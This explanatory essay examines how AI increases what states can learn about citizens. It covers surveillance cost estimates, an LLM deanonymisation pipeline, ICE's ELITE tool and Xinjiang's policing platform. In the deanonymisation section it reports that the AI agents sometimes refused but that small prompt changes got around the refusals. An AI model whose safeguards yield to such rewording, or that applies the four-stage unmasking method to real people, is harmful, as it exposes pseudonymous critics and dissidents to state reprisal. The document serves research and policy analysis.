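# Asymmetric transparency between AI-equipped states and their citizens as a risk of concentrated power

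## What does it mean for a state to see its citizens, and for citizens to see the state?

Every government gathers information about the people it rules, and in most countries people can find out something about what their government does. A transparency asymmetry exists when one side can see much more than the other. For example, a ministry may keep a detailed file on every adult while its own spending, police work and dealings with contractors stay out of public view. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made an old worry about this asymmetry more pressing, because software can now do much of the reading, listening and cross-checking that used to require a limited supply of clerks and detectives. The worry is that a government with such tools could become very hard to remove, perhaps permanently, if nobody outside it can see how it uses them.

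### Legibility

Scholars of the state use "legibility" to mean what a government can reliably observe about its people and act upon. The concept comes from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), and this definition follows Alston and Carugati's *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*. The government must be able to both observe and act, so recordings that nobody can search add nothing to legibility, and neither does a perfect list of tax evaders in a province where no collector dares to go.

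Scott's essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010) gives the everyday example of a small road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it takes them to Guilford, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for the people who use them, but an official with a map of the whole state needs one name per road, and calls it Route 77.

Surnames began in much the same way. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent family name, and Scott asks readers to imagine a tax collector facing a male population in which 90 percent shared six Christian names. In 1427 the government of Florence tried to list all its subjects with their wealth, land and ages. A third of households in the city could declare a second name of some kind, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside, so legibility declined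 with distance from the tax office. The project failed because of resistance and cost. The Spanish governor of the Philippines had more success in 1849. He sent local officials pages from an alphabetical catalogue of surnames to hand out, which left whole towns with names starting with the same letter, and he forbade officials to accept any document that did not use the new names. He expected the project to cost up to 20,000 pesos and bring in at least 100,000 a year.

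Land registers helped the state identify property, as surnames helped it identify people. Village custom might let everyone gather firewood for the hearth but not for sale, and might redistribute shares in a bad year. No outsider could tax such an arrangement. Cadastral maps discarded most of this detail by dividing the land into plots and linking each plot to the name of whoever owed the tax on it.

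None of this is sinister in itself. Scott himself argues that an illegible society hinders any effective intervention, whether the aim is "plunder or public welfare". Officials have to find children to vaccinate them, and the American disease-control agency identified Legionnaires' disease and AIDS through a reporting network of sample hospitals. The evidence on taxation is fairly direct. In a randomised experiment in Liberia, reported in *Becoming Legible to the State*, Okunogbe found that putting the owner's name and a photograph of the property on a tax notice raised the share who paid from 2 percent to over 8 percent, but only when the notice also spelled out the penalties. In *No taxation without informational foundation*, vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023) compare many countries, and Argentina and Chile in depth, and likewise conclude that states with accurate information raise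 revenue more effectively. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of Napoleon's land register in France, adds that the gains may stay local when politics is unstable.

Legibility also changes who holds power inside a state. A ruler who cannot see into the provinces has to govern through local notables and let them keep much of the revenue. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), which studies colonial Mexico, argues that better information lets the centre monitor those notables, which makes it attractive to replace them with its own agents. The centre then has more reason to pay for censuses and tax offices. A sudden gain in information can therefore start a longer process of centralisation.

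### State transparency

Scott compares officials to highway patrolmen in mirrored sunglasses: they have a view of the whole that people without authority do not share. State transparency is the view in the other direction, meaning what the public can find out about the decisions and conduct of its government. Its absence is state opacity. (Alston and Carugati use "opacity" the other way round, for what citizens keep out of official sight. The ordinary word for that is privacy.)

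The public learns about its government through several channels. Elections give rivals a reason to investigate an incumbent's record and give voters a way to act on it. Courts can compel testimony and documents. Legislatures question ministers and examine budgets, journalists publish what they can get, and insiders leak information their superiors want kept secret. Freedom of information (FOI) laws give people a right to request government records, with listed exemptions. Legal rights are a poor guide to how much the public can see in practice. In *Transparency and corruption*, Mungiu-Pippidi (2022) found a large gap between transparency in law and in practice, above all in poor countries.

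A government would have an advantage over its citizens even if each knew as much about the other, because it can usually act on what it learns about a citizen the same day. Citizens need a court, a newspaper or an election before they can do much with what they learn about the government.

### Two quantities, four cases

Legibility and transparency have to be measured separately. Subtracting transparency from legibility would give the same score to a government that knows a lot about its citizens and shows them a lot about itself as to one that knows little and shows little.

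| | High state transparency | Low state transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **High legibility** | Sweden | China |
| **Low legibility** | Liberia (on paper) | Yemen |

Sweden was keeping systematic population records before 1789. It is also so well known for openness that *Measuring Transparency, Again* (Hollyer, Ge and colleagues, 2024), which scores 149 countries on the data their governments release, includes a positive score for Sweden and a negative one for Cuba in its model's starting assumptions. *Authoritarian Privacy* (Jia, 2024) describes China as "the architect of a massive surveillance state". China has also enacted and enforced a number of laws on information privacy, partly to advance its digital economy and protect national security. Those laws do not make the state more visible to its citizens, because rules about who may hold citizens' data do not give the public access to government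 files. Yemen has not held a census since 2004, and its transparency scores were poor and flat until the series stopped, around the time the Houthi movement seized power.

It is hardest to find an example of a state that sees little of its citizens but is visible to them. Liberia passed a freedom of information law in 2010 and, as the tax experiment suggests, has had trouble matching buildings to owners. But a government that keeps few records has little to disclose, and Mungiu-Pippidi's gap between law and practice is widest in such countries. So how much a state sees of its citizens and how much they see of it are separate quantities, but not quite independent.

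The most important comparison is between the two well-informed states. In the closed one, the danger comes from the people now in charge, who can look up who met whom, deal with critics quietly, and expect that nobody will find out. In the open one, officials who try the same thing risk exposure and the loss of their jobs, and the greater danger is that someone else takes control of the state.

Before the Second World War, the Dutch authorities kept an exceptionally comprehensive population register for ordinary administrative purposes. In May 1941, under German occupation, Amsterdam's statistical office combined that register with a compulsory registration of Jews and the business registry to draw a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews. The map and the lists of residents guided the round-ups, and the occupiers eventually deported sixty-five thousand people from the city. Scott notes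 that the same information could in principle have been used to feed the city's Jews as easily as to deport them, which is why good intentions at the time of collection offer so little protection. When the government changes, registers often outlast independent courts and newspapers. This can happen without an invasion, since an elected government can set about closing an open state from within.

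Still, openness offers some protection. Anyone who wants to misuse an open state's files with impunity must first end that openness, which takes time and happens partly in public view.

### How scholars measure each side

To ask whether the gap is widening, one would like numbers for both quantities. Three indices come closest, and all of them are ingenious.

Two infer or count what states know. Lee and Zhang start from the fact that people who rarely deal with the state tend not to know exactly how old they are. In Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, where the concept still went by "state presence" (their 2017 article took up Scott's word), they give three reasons. States attach rights and duties to age, such as voting, schooling and conscription; they issue documents that carry a birth date; and their schools teach the arithmetic. Where these are missing, people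 asked for their age give a round number, and a census shows implausible spikes at 30, 40 and 50. Demographers call this heaping, and a standard measure of it is the Myers index:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{d=0}^{9} |p_d - 10|$$

Here $p_d$ is the percentage of people whose reported age ends in the digit $d$, adjusted for there being fewer people at older ages. With accurate reporting, each digit gets about 10 percent and $M$ is near 0. If everyone gave an age ending in zero, $M$ would be 90. $M$ is roughly the smallest percentage of people who must have given a wrong last digit. Russia's 1897 census scores 15.1, according to Broadstreet's *Count me if you can*, about the same as Mexico in 1960 or Haiti in 1971.

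The second index tracks institutions. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020) covers 85 states since 1789 and records whether each had a regular census, a civil register of births and deaths, a population register, a statistical agency and a published statistical yearbook. STANCE's *Information Capacity Dataset Codebook* (2019) gives 30 points to a census drawn from a continuously updated register, 20 to a modern door-to-door census and 10 to a cruder count, and it deducts a point for each year beyond ten without a new census. Information capacity rose with extensions of the right to vote but not with greater political competition. The link with voting rights counts against the view that legibility is a dictator's project.

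For the other side, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, in *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy*, had the neat idea that "missing data are data". They look at which economic and social statistics each government reports to international organisations, and treat openness as a hidden trait that makes reporting more likely:

$$\Pr(\text{country } c \text{ reports item } j \text{ in year } t) = \text{logit}^{-1}(\delta_j + \beta_j T_{c,t})$$

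$T$ is the country's transparency that year, $\delta_j$ reflects how commonly governments report the item, and $\beta_j$ reflects how well reporting it predicts reporting the other items. The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability. For an item with $\delta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, a country with $T = 0$ has a 50 percent chance of reporting it and a country with $T = 2$ has an 88 percent chance.

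These indices leave much of the question unanswered. Age heaping stops distinguishing countries once everyone knows their exact age, which happened in rich countries long before mobile phones. The institutional index also has a maximum score that countries can reach, and because it rewards yearbooks, it partly measures what citizens can see of the state. The transparency index cannot fully distinguish a government that refuses to publish data from one that has none. It also covers data on the economy and society, so a government could report every statistic on time and disclose nothing about its secret police.

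Trends in transparency need particular care because recent data can be incomplete. The original transparency index showed openness falling worldwide after 2005, with marked drops from 2008 to 2010. When Hollyer and colleagues rebuilt it from later data, the decline disappeared, because countries had reported late and the World Bank had since filled in the gaps. Anyone who finds that governments have become more secretive in the past few years should first check whether late reporting explains it.

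### Domination, entrenchment and lock-in

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power is never used. His example is the slave of a kindly master, who may do as he pleases all day but only with the master's permission. On this account, a government that holds files on everyone and answers to nobody would dominate its people even if it never opened the files. Power that the people effectively control is not domination, so being legible to an open state differs from being legible to a closed one.

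Defenders of the older idea of freedom as non-interference, among them Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that an unused power restricts people only so far as it makes actual interference probable. On their view, a slave whose master will certainly never interfere has lost little freedom. The dispute matters less here because files last for decades and pass to successors who may be less kind, so even a critic of Pettit should put the chance of eventual interference well above zero.

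Domination alone does not keep anyone in office, and three further terms describe the steps beyond it. Power concentration means that a small group gains power that nobody else can effectively check. Entrenchment means that rulers become harder to remove, by election or otherwise, and it comes in degrees. Authoritarian lock-in is entrenchment so strong that the regime could last indefinitely. Many regimes have been entrenched, but none so far could plausibly have lasted forever.

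The argument that AI could bring lock-in about is a chain of separate claims:

1. AI greatly raises legibility, and the information it yields is good enough to act on.
2. State transparency does not keep pace, or falls.
3. The resulting asymmetry entrenches rulers, who can find and break up opposition early while their opponents learn too little to organise against them.
4. Entrenchment of this kind can harden into lock-in, because it removes the things that brought down earlier regimes.
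5. Laws, disclosure rules and refusals to cooperate do not survive a government that wants to be rid of them.

If each claim has a four-in-five chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is about one in three. That is far too high to ignore, but low enough that each claim is worth checking. Great harm is also possible even if one of the later claims is false, since a regime could last forty years without locking itself in.

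The best existing data on state opacity and regime survival complicate the claim about entrenchment. Hollyer and colleagues found that autocracies which publish more economic data face more mass unrest, which is consistent with the idea that shared information helps people protest together. These autocracies also face fewer coups, because members of the inner circle rally to the leader when mass unrest threatens them all. In the 2024 update, 39 of 40 re-run estimates fell within the original confidence intervals, although a link with general strikes disappeared. An autocrat who hides economic data may therefore face less unrest but a higher risk of a coup.

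## How does AI change what a state can learn about its citizens?

The argument about lock-in starts from the claim that AI greatly increases legibility, or how much a state can learn about its citizens. The best reason to believe it is that governments have long held more data than their staff could use. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the scale of collection at the US National Security Agency, whose director wanted to "collect it all". Ball (2026) writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the agency, after spending billions of dollars, struggled to name a success for Congress and could point to only one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. London has a similar problem on a smaller scale, with cameras throughout the city but hardly anyone watching the footage.

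States therefore learned little from most of that material. They lacked the labour to analyse it, so how much AI matters depends on which kinds of labour it replaces.

### Five steps

A ministry that wants to know who organised a march has to collect material, link it to people, infer what it means, search it for an answer, and act on what it finds.

Before the internet, a state that wanted to collect information on someone had to pay people to follow him and note where he went and whom he met. Phones, bank cards and email removed most of that cost well before the current wave of AI, so AI changes this step least. The exception is closed groups, which the police used to enter by recruiting an informant. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build up a posting history over months and then win admission to the Signal and Telegram groups where protesters coordinate. He argues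 that every component of this hypothetical scenario already exists.

Linking means establishing that the phone outside the town hall and the account that posted the route both belong to a particular woman on the electoral roll. This has been easy for decades with structured data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two classic results: zip code, birth date and gender single out 87 percent of Americans, and four records of where and when someone was single out 95 percent of the people in a mobile phone dataset. But much of what people reveal about themselves is in ordinary prose, and until recently only a patient investigator could match it to other records. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do much of this matching.

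An agency still can't tell from the linked records who organised anything. To find out, it has to go through the messages and calls, and an hour of conversation used to take at least an hour of an officer's time. A model can summarise that hour almost at once, and the agency can run as many copies of the model as it can pay for.

Searching a state's records used to depend on a clerk having filed the material under the right heading, or on an investigator guessing the right keyword. With AI, an official can ask a question in plain language, even years after the material was recorded and about someone who interested nobody at the time.

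The ministry then has to act against the organiser. Freezing a bank account or refusing a passport takes a few keystrokes, and software could do either without a person. An arrest still takes a team of officers, a vehicle and a cell. AI therefore helps most with the three middle steps. It leaves the ministry with many more names than it has officers to send, but lets it choose better where to send them.

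### Mass surveillance and mass spying

In *AI and Spying* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective hired to put someone under surveillance reports where the person went, what they bought and whom they talked to, while one hired to spy on the same person plants a bug and reports what they said.

Computers made surveillance a mass activity, because machines log movements and purchases as a by-product of ordinary life. They did much less for spying on conversations. States have long been able to tap phones and bug rooms, spyware is good at getting into phones, and censors can block posts that contain particular words. But keyword filters are crude and easy to dodge, so a person still had to listen, which limited spying to a few targets at a time.

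Schneier argues that AI removes this limit. His examples of surveillance questions concern behaviour, such as listing every red sedan that used a road last month, or finding pairs of phones that approached each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later while moving apart. With the contents of conversations available in bulk, an official could also ask who has discussed a topic in the past month, or whether anyone told a suspect to do what he did. The official could map an organisation by finding a person who gives similar instructions to several people, then tracing whom those people pass them on to.

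This is a serious change for someone planning opposition. A careful organiser could keep out of surveillance records by meeting few people and buying nothing unusual, but every organiser has to tell others what to do. Encryption still protects messages in transit, but it doesn't help if a phone is compromised, the room has a microphone or a member of the group hands over the chat.

Schneier wrote of mass spying as something about to arrive, but AI video search is already in use. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) relays a Financial Times report, with information from Israel, Iran and Russia, on tools that let intelligence officers search footage in ordinary language. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches. With the new ones, an officer can ask for a bag passing between two men, someone who keeps changing outfits during the day, or a freshly painted car. A European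 official whose country uses the technology in its cities told the newspaper: "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects".

### What would it cost to watch every camera?

In February and March 2026, the Pentagon was in dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that much mass surveillance is already legal in the United States and has been held back only by a shortage of people to look at the data. He then gives a well-known estimate of what it would cost to have AI do that work instead.

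He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, and 1,000 tokens per frame. (A token is the unit in which AI companies measure and charge for what goes into a model.) He takes the price of a decent open model that accepts images to be 10 cents per million tokens. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so each camera supplies about 3.15 million frames:

$$10^{8}\ \text{cameras} \times 3.15\times10^{6}\ \text{frames} \times 10^{3}\ \text{tokens} \times \frac{\$0.10}{10^{6}\ \text{tokens}} \approx \$31.5\ \text{billion}$$

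That is $315 per camera per year. Watching the same cameras around the clock would take about 21 million guards working forty-hour weeks, if each guard could watch twenty screens.

The multiplication is right, and the result scales directly with each assumption, so it is easy to see which ones matter.

| Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures | $31.5 billion |
| 70 million cameras | $22 billion |
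| One frame per second | $315 billion |
| Software discards nine frames in ten because nothing has changed | $3.2 billion |
| Only one million cameras, in places the government cares about | $315 million |

*I want the deal that the US government got* quotes the figure of 70 million from a court brief supporting Anthropic. That figure is for 2018, so 100 million is reasonable for today. The frame rate matters more, because a car at 30 miles an hour covers about 130 metres in ten seconds and could easily pass a street camera between two frames. But most cameras film empty scenes for most of the night, and software that needs little computing power can filter out that footage before it reaches the model.

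Patel's price covers only the model's input. Writing a fifty-token note on every frame, at four times the input price, would add about 20 percent. He also leaves out storage, which a state would need to search past footage. At 100 kilobytes a frame, a year of frames comes to about 32 exabytes, and keeping them at two cents per gigabyte per month would cost about $7.6 billion a year. The notes would take up roughly a five-hundredth of the space, so a government could delete the images and store a searchable written record from every camera for about $15 million a year.

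Probably no one could buy this much computing at the listed price, either. The scheme needs ten billion tokens a second, around the clock, which is about twenty times the rate Google reported across all its products in October 2025. Capacity has grown since, but a buyer on that scale would push up the price.

The biggest omission is access to the feeds. Most cameras belong to shops, offices and householders, and many record to a local device that overwrites its footage every few weeks. A government would have to buy, demand or seize the footage, and whether it may legally buy it is a separate question. Access is much easier where one company already runs a network and holds the recordings. Ball's example is Flock, an American firm whose cameras track licence plates. I expect a real system would grow from networks like that and never reach every camera.

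Patel also claims that a given level of AI capability gets ten times cheaper every year, which would cut the bill from about $30 billion in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 and about $3 million in 2030. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the same rate in February 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025), citing a roughly 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is a fair description of those years, though Altman has a commercial interest in the claim. More recent evidence is less favourable. Patel (2026), in *Why smarter AI models could drive up compute prices 10x*, reports that short-term rental prices for AI chips had risen 40 percent from their February low by August, and that Anthropic's profit margin on running its models had jumped from 40 to 80 percent. Smaller models may continue to match the previous year's larger ones, but rising chip prices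 push costs up.

The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence, so it could afford the bill in 2030 even if costs fell more slowly than tenfold a year. The bill would be about $390 million if costs fell threefold a year, and about $2 billion if they halved each year. The tenfold claim matters more for poorer governments and how soon they could do the same.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

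People who criticise a government online often use a pseudonym. Lermen and colleagues tested how well pseudonyms protect against deanonymisation, which means identifying the person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record. They mostly took accounts whose owners were already known, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and tried to match the accounts to their owners again. They did not unmask pseudonymous users on the discussion sites they studied, because that would have been unethical and they could not have checked the answers.

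Their simplest test used an AI agent with web search. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The agent received a cleaned summary of each person's posts and was asked to identify them. It named 226 correctly (67 percent), named 25 wrongly and mostly abstained on the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, for work that could take a human investigator hours. At that price, trying 100,000 accounts would cost $100,000 to $400,000. The agent identified a smaller share of two small groups of Reddit users: 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice.

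One test did involve people whose identities were hidden. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists. As far as the researchers could judge by hand, it got nine right and two wrong.

A web agent is hard to study, because nobody can tell how much of the work the search engine did. The researchers therefore also built a pipeline with four stages:

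1. **Extract.** An LLM reads a person's posts and lists the details that could identify them, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby.
2. **Search.** Software turns each list into an embedding, a string of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds the closest candidates among thousands of known profiles.
3. **Reason.** A stronger model compares the leading candidates with the target and picks one, or none.
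4. **Calibrate.** The system ranks its guesses by confidence and keeps only those above a threshold. In one experiment an LLM did the ranking by comparing proposed matches in pairs, in a tournament like those used in chess.

A stricter threshold raises precision, the share of the system's guesses that are right, but lowers recall, the share of identifiable people it finds. For comparison, the researchers adapted the best-known older attack, which Narayanan and Shmatikov used in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews.

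| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision, older method | Recall at 90% precision, LLM pipeline | Recall at 99% precision, older method | Recall at 99% precision, LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 54.2% | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit user's earlier comments to later ones | 10,000 | 0.4% | 67.3% | 0.2% | 38.4% |
| Reddit user across film forums | 9,781 | near 0% | 8.5% | 0% | 2.8% |

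In the LinkedIn test, search alone found 4.4 percent of people at 99 percent precision, and adding the reasoning stage raised that to 45.1 percent.

The pipeline performed weakly when it could use only opinions about films, as the average user had mentioned just 2.5 of the same titles in both sets of posts. Recall at 90 percent precision was 3.1 percent for users with one film in common and 48.1 percent for those with ten or more. People who say little, and nothing distinctive, are still hard to find. Political organisers can seldom protect themselves this way, because they have to say a good deal, often about one town or workplace.

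There are two reasons to discount the headline numbers. People who link their account to their CV are careless about anonymity compared with a dissident, as the researchers acknowledge, and two halves of one Reddit history resemble each other more than two accounts that someone has tried to keep apart. The table also assumes that every target really is somewhere among the candidates. When some are not, precision becomes:

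$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + \pi W + (1-\pi)F}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of targets who are among the candidates, $R$ is recall, $W$ is the share of targets among the candidates whom the system matches to the wrong person, and $F$ is the share of targets not among the candidates for whom it names someone. The researchers report that even if only one target in 10,000 has a true match, a version of the pipeline keeps at least 9 percent recall at 90 percent precision.

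That claim is stronger than the data support. With $\pi = 0.0001$ and $R = 0.09$, precision of 90 percent requires $F$ to be about one in a million or less, but the researchers estimated $F$ from only 5,000 accounts. Even if the system made no false matches among those accounts, the true rate could be as high as six in 10,000, and fewer than 2 percent of the names it produced would then be right. The results for well-chosen candidate pools still hold, but searching a whole platform for a handful of people remains unproven. False alarms are a large enough problem to need separate treatment.

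Unlike the researchers, a government can assemble a good pool of candidates, such as everyone registered in one city. It can also often identify an account's owner without analyzing any text, by ordering a phone company or a domestic platform to name them. The technique matters most for foreign platforms that refuse such orders. Safeguards in commercial models offer limited protection. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen's plain summary of the work, reports that the agents sometimes refused to help but that small changes to the prompt got around this. No one monitors how open models are used.

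### Linked databases in US immigration enforcement

The clearest American example of these steps in daily use is ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a tool that the data-analysis company Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Much of what the public knows about it comes from a user guide that the news site 404 Media obtained and published.

ELITE uses records that other parts of government gathered for other reasons. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* names the Department of Health and Human Services as a source of addresses, and Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026) specifies Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Particle News' *Guide and deposition link ICE raids to ELITE targeting app* also lists the agency that handles visa and citizenship applications,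 and a system called CLEAR, which may be a commercial product of Thomson Reuters. The list may be growing. Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, reports on records indicating that ICE wants to add data from LexisNexis, a large broker of personal information, to a Palantir system.

The output is a map of potential targets for deportation. Clicking on one opens a file with the person's name, photograph, date of birth and immigration number, and a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to live at the address shown. An officer can filter the people by criminal record or location, or draw a shape around an area and select everyone inside it.

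In a sworn deposition about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, an ICE officer said that agents used the app to find "target-rich" areas, giving priority to dense clusters of people with high scores. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* points out that such a system favours sending officers to a neighbourhood over being certain about any one address. People who live nearby are then more likely to meet an officer, even if they appear in no database.

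*From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, describes the tool much more modestly. The department says that ELITE produces "normalized address data" and is not meant to be a principal basis for legally significant decisions, which exempts it from the stricter rules for "high impact" AI. The deposition is hard to reconcile with that description. An address list that determines which streets officers visit is a large part of the targeting, even if an officer makes each arrest. The department may still be right that the software is simple. ELITE's main contribution appears to be linking records, which is powerful because someone who filled in a form to see a doctor has in effect told ICE where they live.

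ICE seems to have controlled access to ELITE loosely. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that new staff could use it before passing background checks. According to Fortune, ICE is also buying another Palantir platform, ImmigrationOS, to "track immigrants' movements" under a $30 million contract that runs through 2027.

### China's policing platforms

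China's best-documented surveillance system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, the western region where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials use to access the platform, had the app reverse engineered, and published the findings in its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

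The platform uses data from checkpoints, cameras, devices that detect nearby phones, and vehicle, health and banking records. Officials also visit homes and enter details such as a person's height and the colour of their car. The app lists types of people for officials to pay attention to, including those who avoid using the front door or enthusiastically collect money for mosques. It treats dozens of network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many services for getting around censorship.

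The Xinjiang platform can alert a local official when someone uses an unusual amount of electricity, drives a car registered to another person, or leaves their home area without permission. The official has to investigate, record the explanation and say whether the police should look further. These answers go back into the file as material for later alerts. The software can therefore start an enquiry itself, whereas in ELITE, as far as the public evidence shows, an officer starts one by choosing an area.

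According to leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and put 706 in criminal detention.

*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes modern surveillance systems as combining massive data collection with "black-box inference", where nobody can see how the software reached its conclusion. Data collection in Xinjiang was massive, but the rules in the app's code were mostly simple conditions, such as whether a car's driver was also its owner. Xinjiang in 2017 shows how far a state can get with crude software when it has an enormous number of officials and no court to stop it.

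Police elsewhere in China have been buying software that needs fewer staff. Reuters reported in 2022, from a review of government documents, that dozens of Chinese public bodies had bought systems known as "one person, one file". Older systems left officers to organise the data they gathered. The newer ones use AI to sort images and records into a single file for each resident and update it with new sightings.

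## Do false alarms and distorted data limit what the state really knows?

Even if the police have a file on every resident, a person or program must still pick out the few people who might organise against the government from the many who never will. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that errors in this sorting put a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach".

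Predictive software gives each person a score, and as with any predictive system, someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as suspicious. If the threshold is low, the police harass many loyal or indifferent people, who then have a grievance, and if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They argue that better engineering cannot remove it, because a ruler can only choose which kind of error to have more of.

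### The arithmetic of rare opponents

How much the errors matter depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the thing searched for is in the population searched. Take a city of a million people, 100 of whom are organising opposition, and a test that is 99 percent accurate both ways: it flags 99 percent of the organisers and clears 99 percent of everyone else. The test finds 99 of the 100. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. The police end up with 10,098 names, and the share of them who are organisers is

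$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%$$

Moving the threshold changes these numbers a lot. Suppose the scores of organisers and of everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that the middle threshold correctly classifies 99 percent of each group.

| Threshold | Organisers found, out of 100 | Other people flagged | Share of the list who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99.9 | 59,000 | 0.2% |
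| Middle | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| High | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Very high | 82 | 100 | 45% |

On these assumptions the dilemma looks fairly mild, since a ruler can eliminate 99 percent of the false alarms by letting 17 more organisers go free. Real scores would separate people less cleanly, because journalists, lawyers and the sisters of organisers resemble organisers in most of the ways a computer can measure, so they would also score high. No public evidence suggests that any state has a test this good for political intentions.

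The police could also test the suspects again. A second check, also 99 percent accurate and independent of the first, would flag 98 of the 99 organisers and only about 100 of the 9,999 others, so about half of the people still under suspicion would be organisers. A third check of the same kind would leave 97 organisers and one other person.

A second test removes most false alarms only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose the first test flags a man because he shares a flat with an organiser. Their phones are in the same place, they pay the same landlord, and their messages mention the same friends, so any second test that draws on those records will probably flag him too. Running one model twice on the same file is close to the worst case. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that both tests share, the second test leaves about 1,090 innocent people flagged alongside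 the 98 organisers, and further tests that make the same errors never bring that number below 1,000. If half of the false alarms have a shared cause, about 5,050 innocent people remain after the second test.

AI matters here mainly because it makes further checks cheap. If each of the 10,098 names took an officer a day to check, the list would take forty officers a year. At the $1 to $4 per account that Lermen and colleagues paid for deanonymisation, an agent could check everyone on it for $10,000 to $40,000. The agent could also use different evidence, by reading the messages of people whom the first test flagged for their movements, which makes shared errors less likely. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe human review as a bottleneck where alerts pile up, but that part of their case is already weakening. More computing can also lower the error rate, which contradicts their claim that no amount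 of processing power can change the arithmetic of error rates and base rates.

A state still has great difficulty learning its error rate. A bank learns that its fraud detector made a mistake when the customer complains. In a country without independent courts, police who detain everyone on a list seldom learn which detainees were harmless. Confessions don't help much, because frightened people confess to things they haven't done.

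### People learn what the software looks for

Citizens who know which signals the police rely on stop sending them. They leave their phones at home, move to private chats and invent new slang. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The best evidence on how much distorted data degrades AI comes from censorship. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, the political scientist Eddie Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a political-sensitivity model from a real Chinese social media company. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that accuracy fell as repression rose, especially during political crises. People who censor themselves don't write the posts that would have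 taught the software what dissent looks like. Training it on more self-censored posts barely helped, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped a good deal.

The remedy has limits because people inside China use puns and allusions that seldom appear on foreign platforms. According to Law's *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), human reviewers therefore still make the final judgment in ambiguous cases. Law, an exiled Hong Kong democracy activist, advises Chinese dissidents on Western platforms to write plainly so that they don't give censors examples of coded speech.

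Large language models probably weaken this limit considerably. They train on huge amounts of text from across the internet, so they start with much of the outside material that Yang had to add, and they can often work out a pun from its context. Censorship does handicap China's own models, though. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview published by Truex, the political scientist Jennifer Pan describes asking DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about tickets for the Great Wall. When the conversation reached Mao Zedong, the whole chat disappeared. Molly Roberts, the other political scientist interviewed, points out that software that can't discuss politics makes a poor political censor. But some of this filtering happens in the app rather than the model, and a security ministry could presumably use the model without the app.

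Better models should detect new code words sooner, though they are unlikely to do so immediately. A short delay can give people enough time to protest. In late November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against covid lockdowns over a single weekend, some of them holding blank sheets of paper that gave the censors no words to search for.

### What officials put into the system

Distortion also comes from inside the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials have reason to hide trouble when ordered to deliver stability and to invent it when ordered to be vigilant. Firms that sell surveillance software also gain from overstating its reliability.

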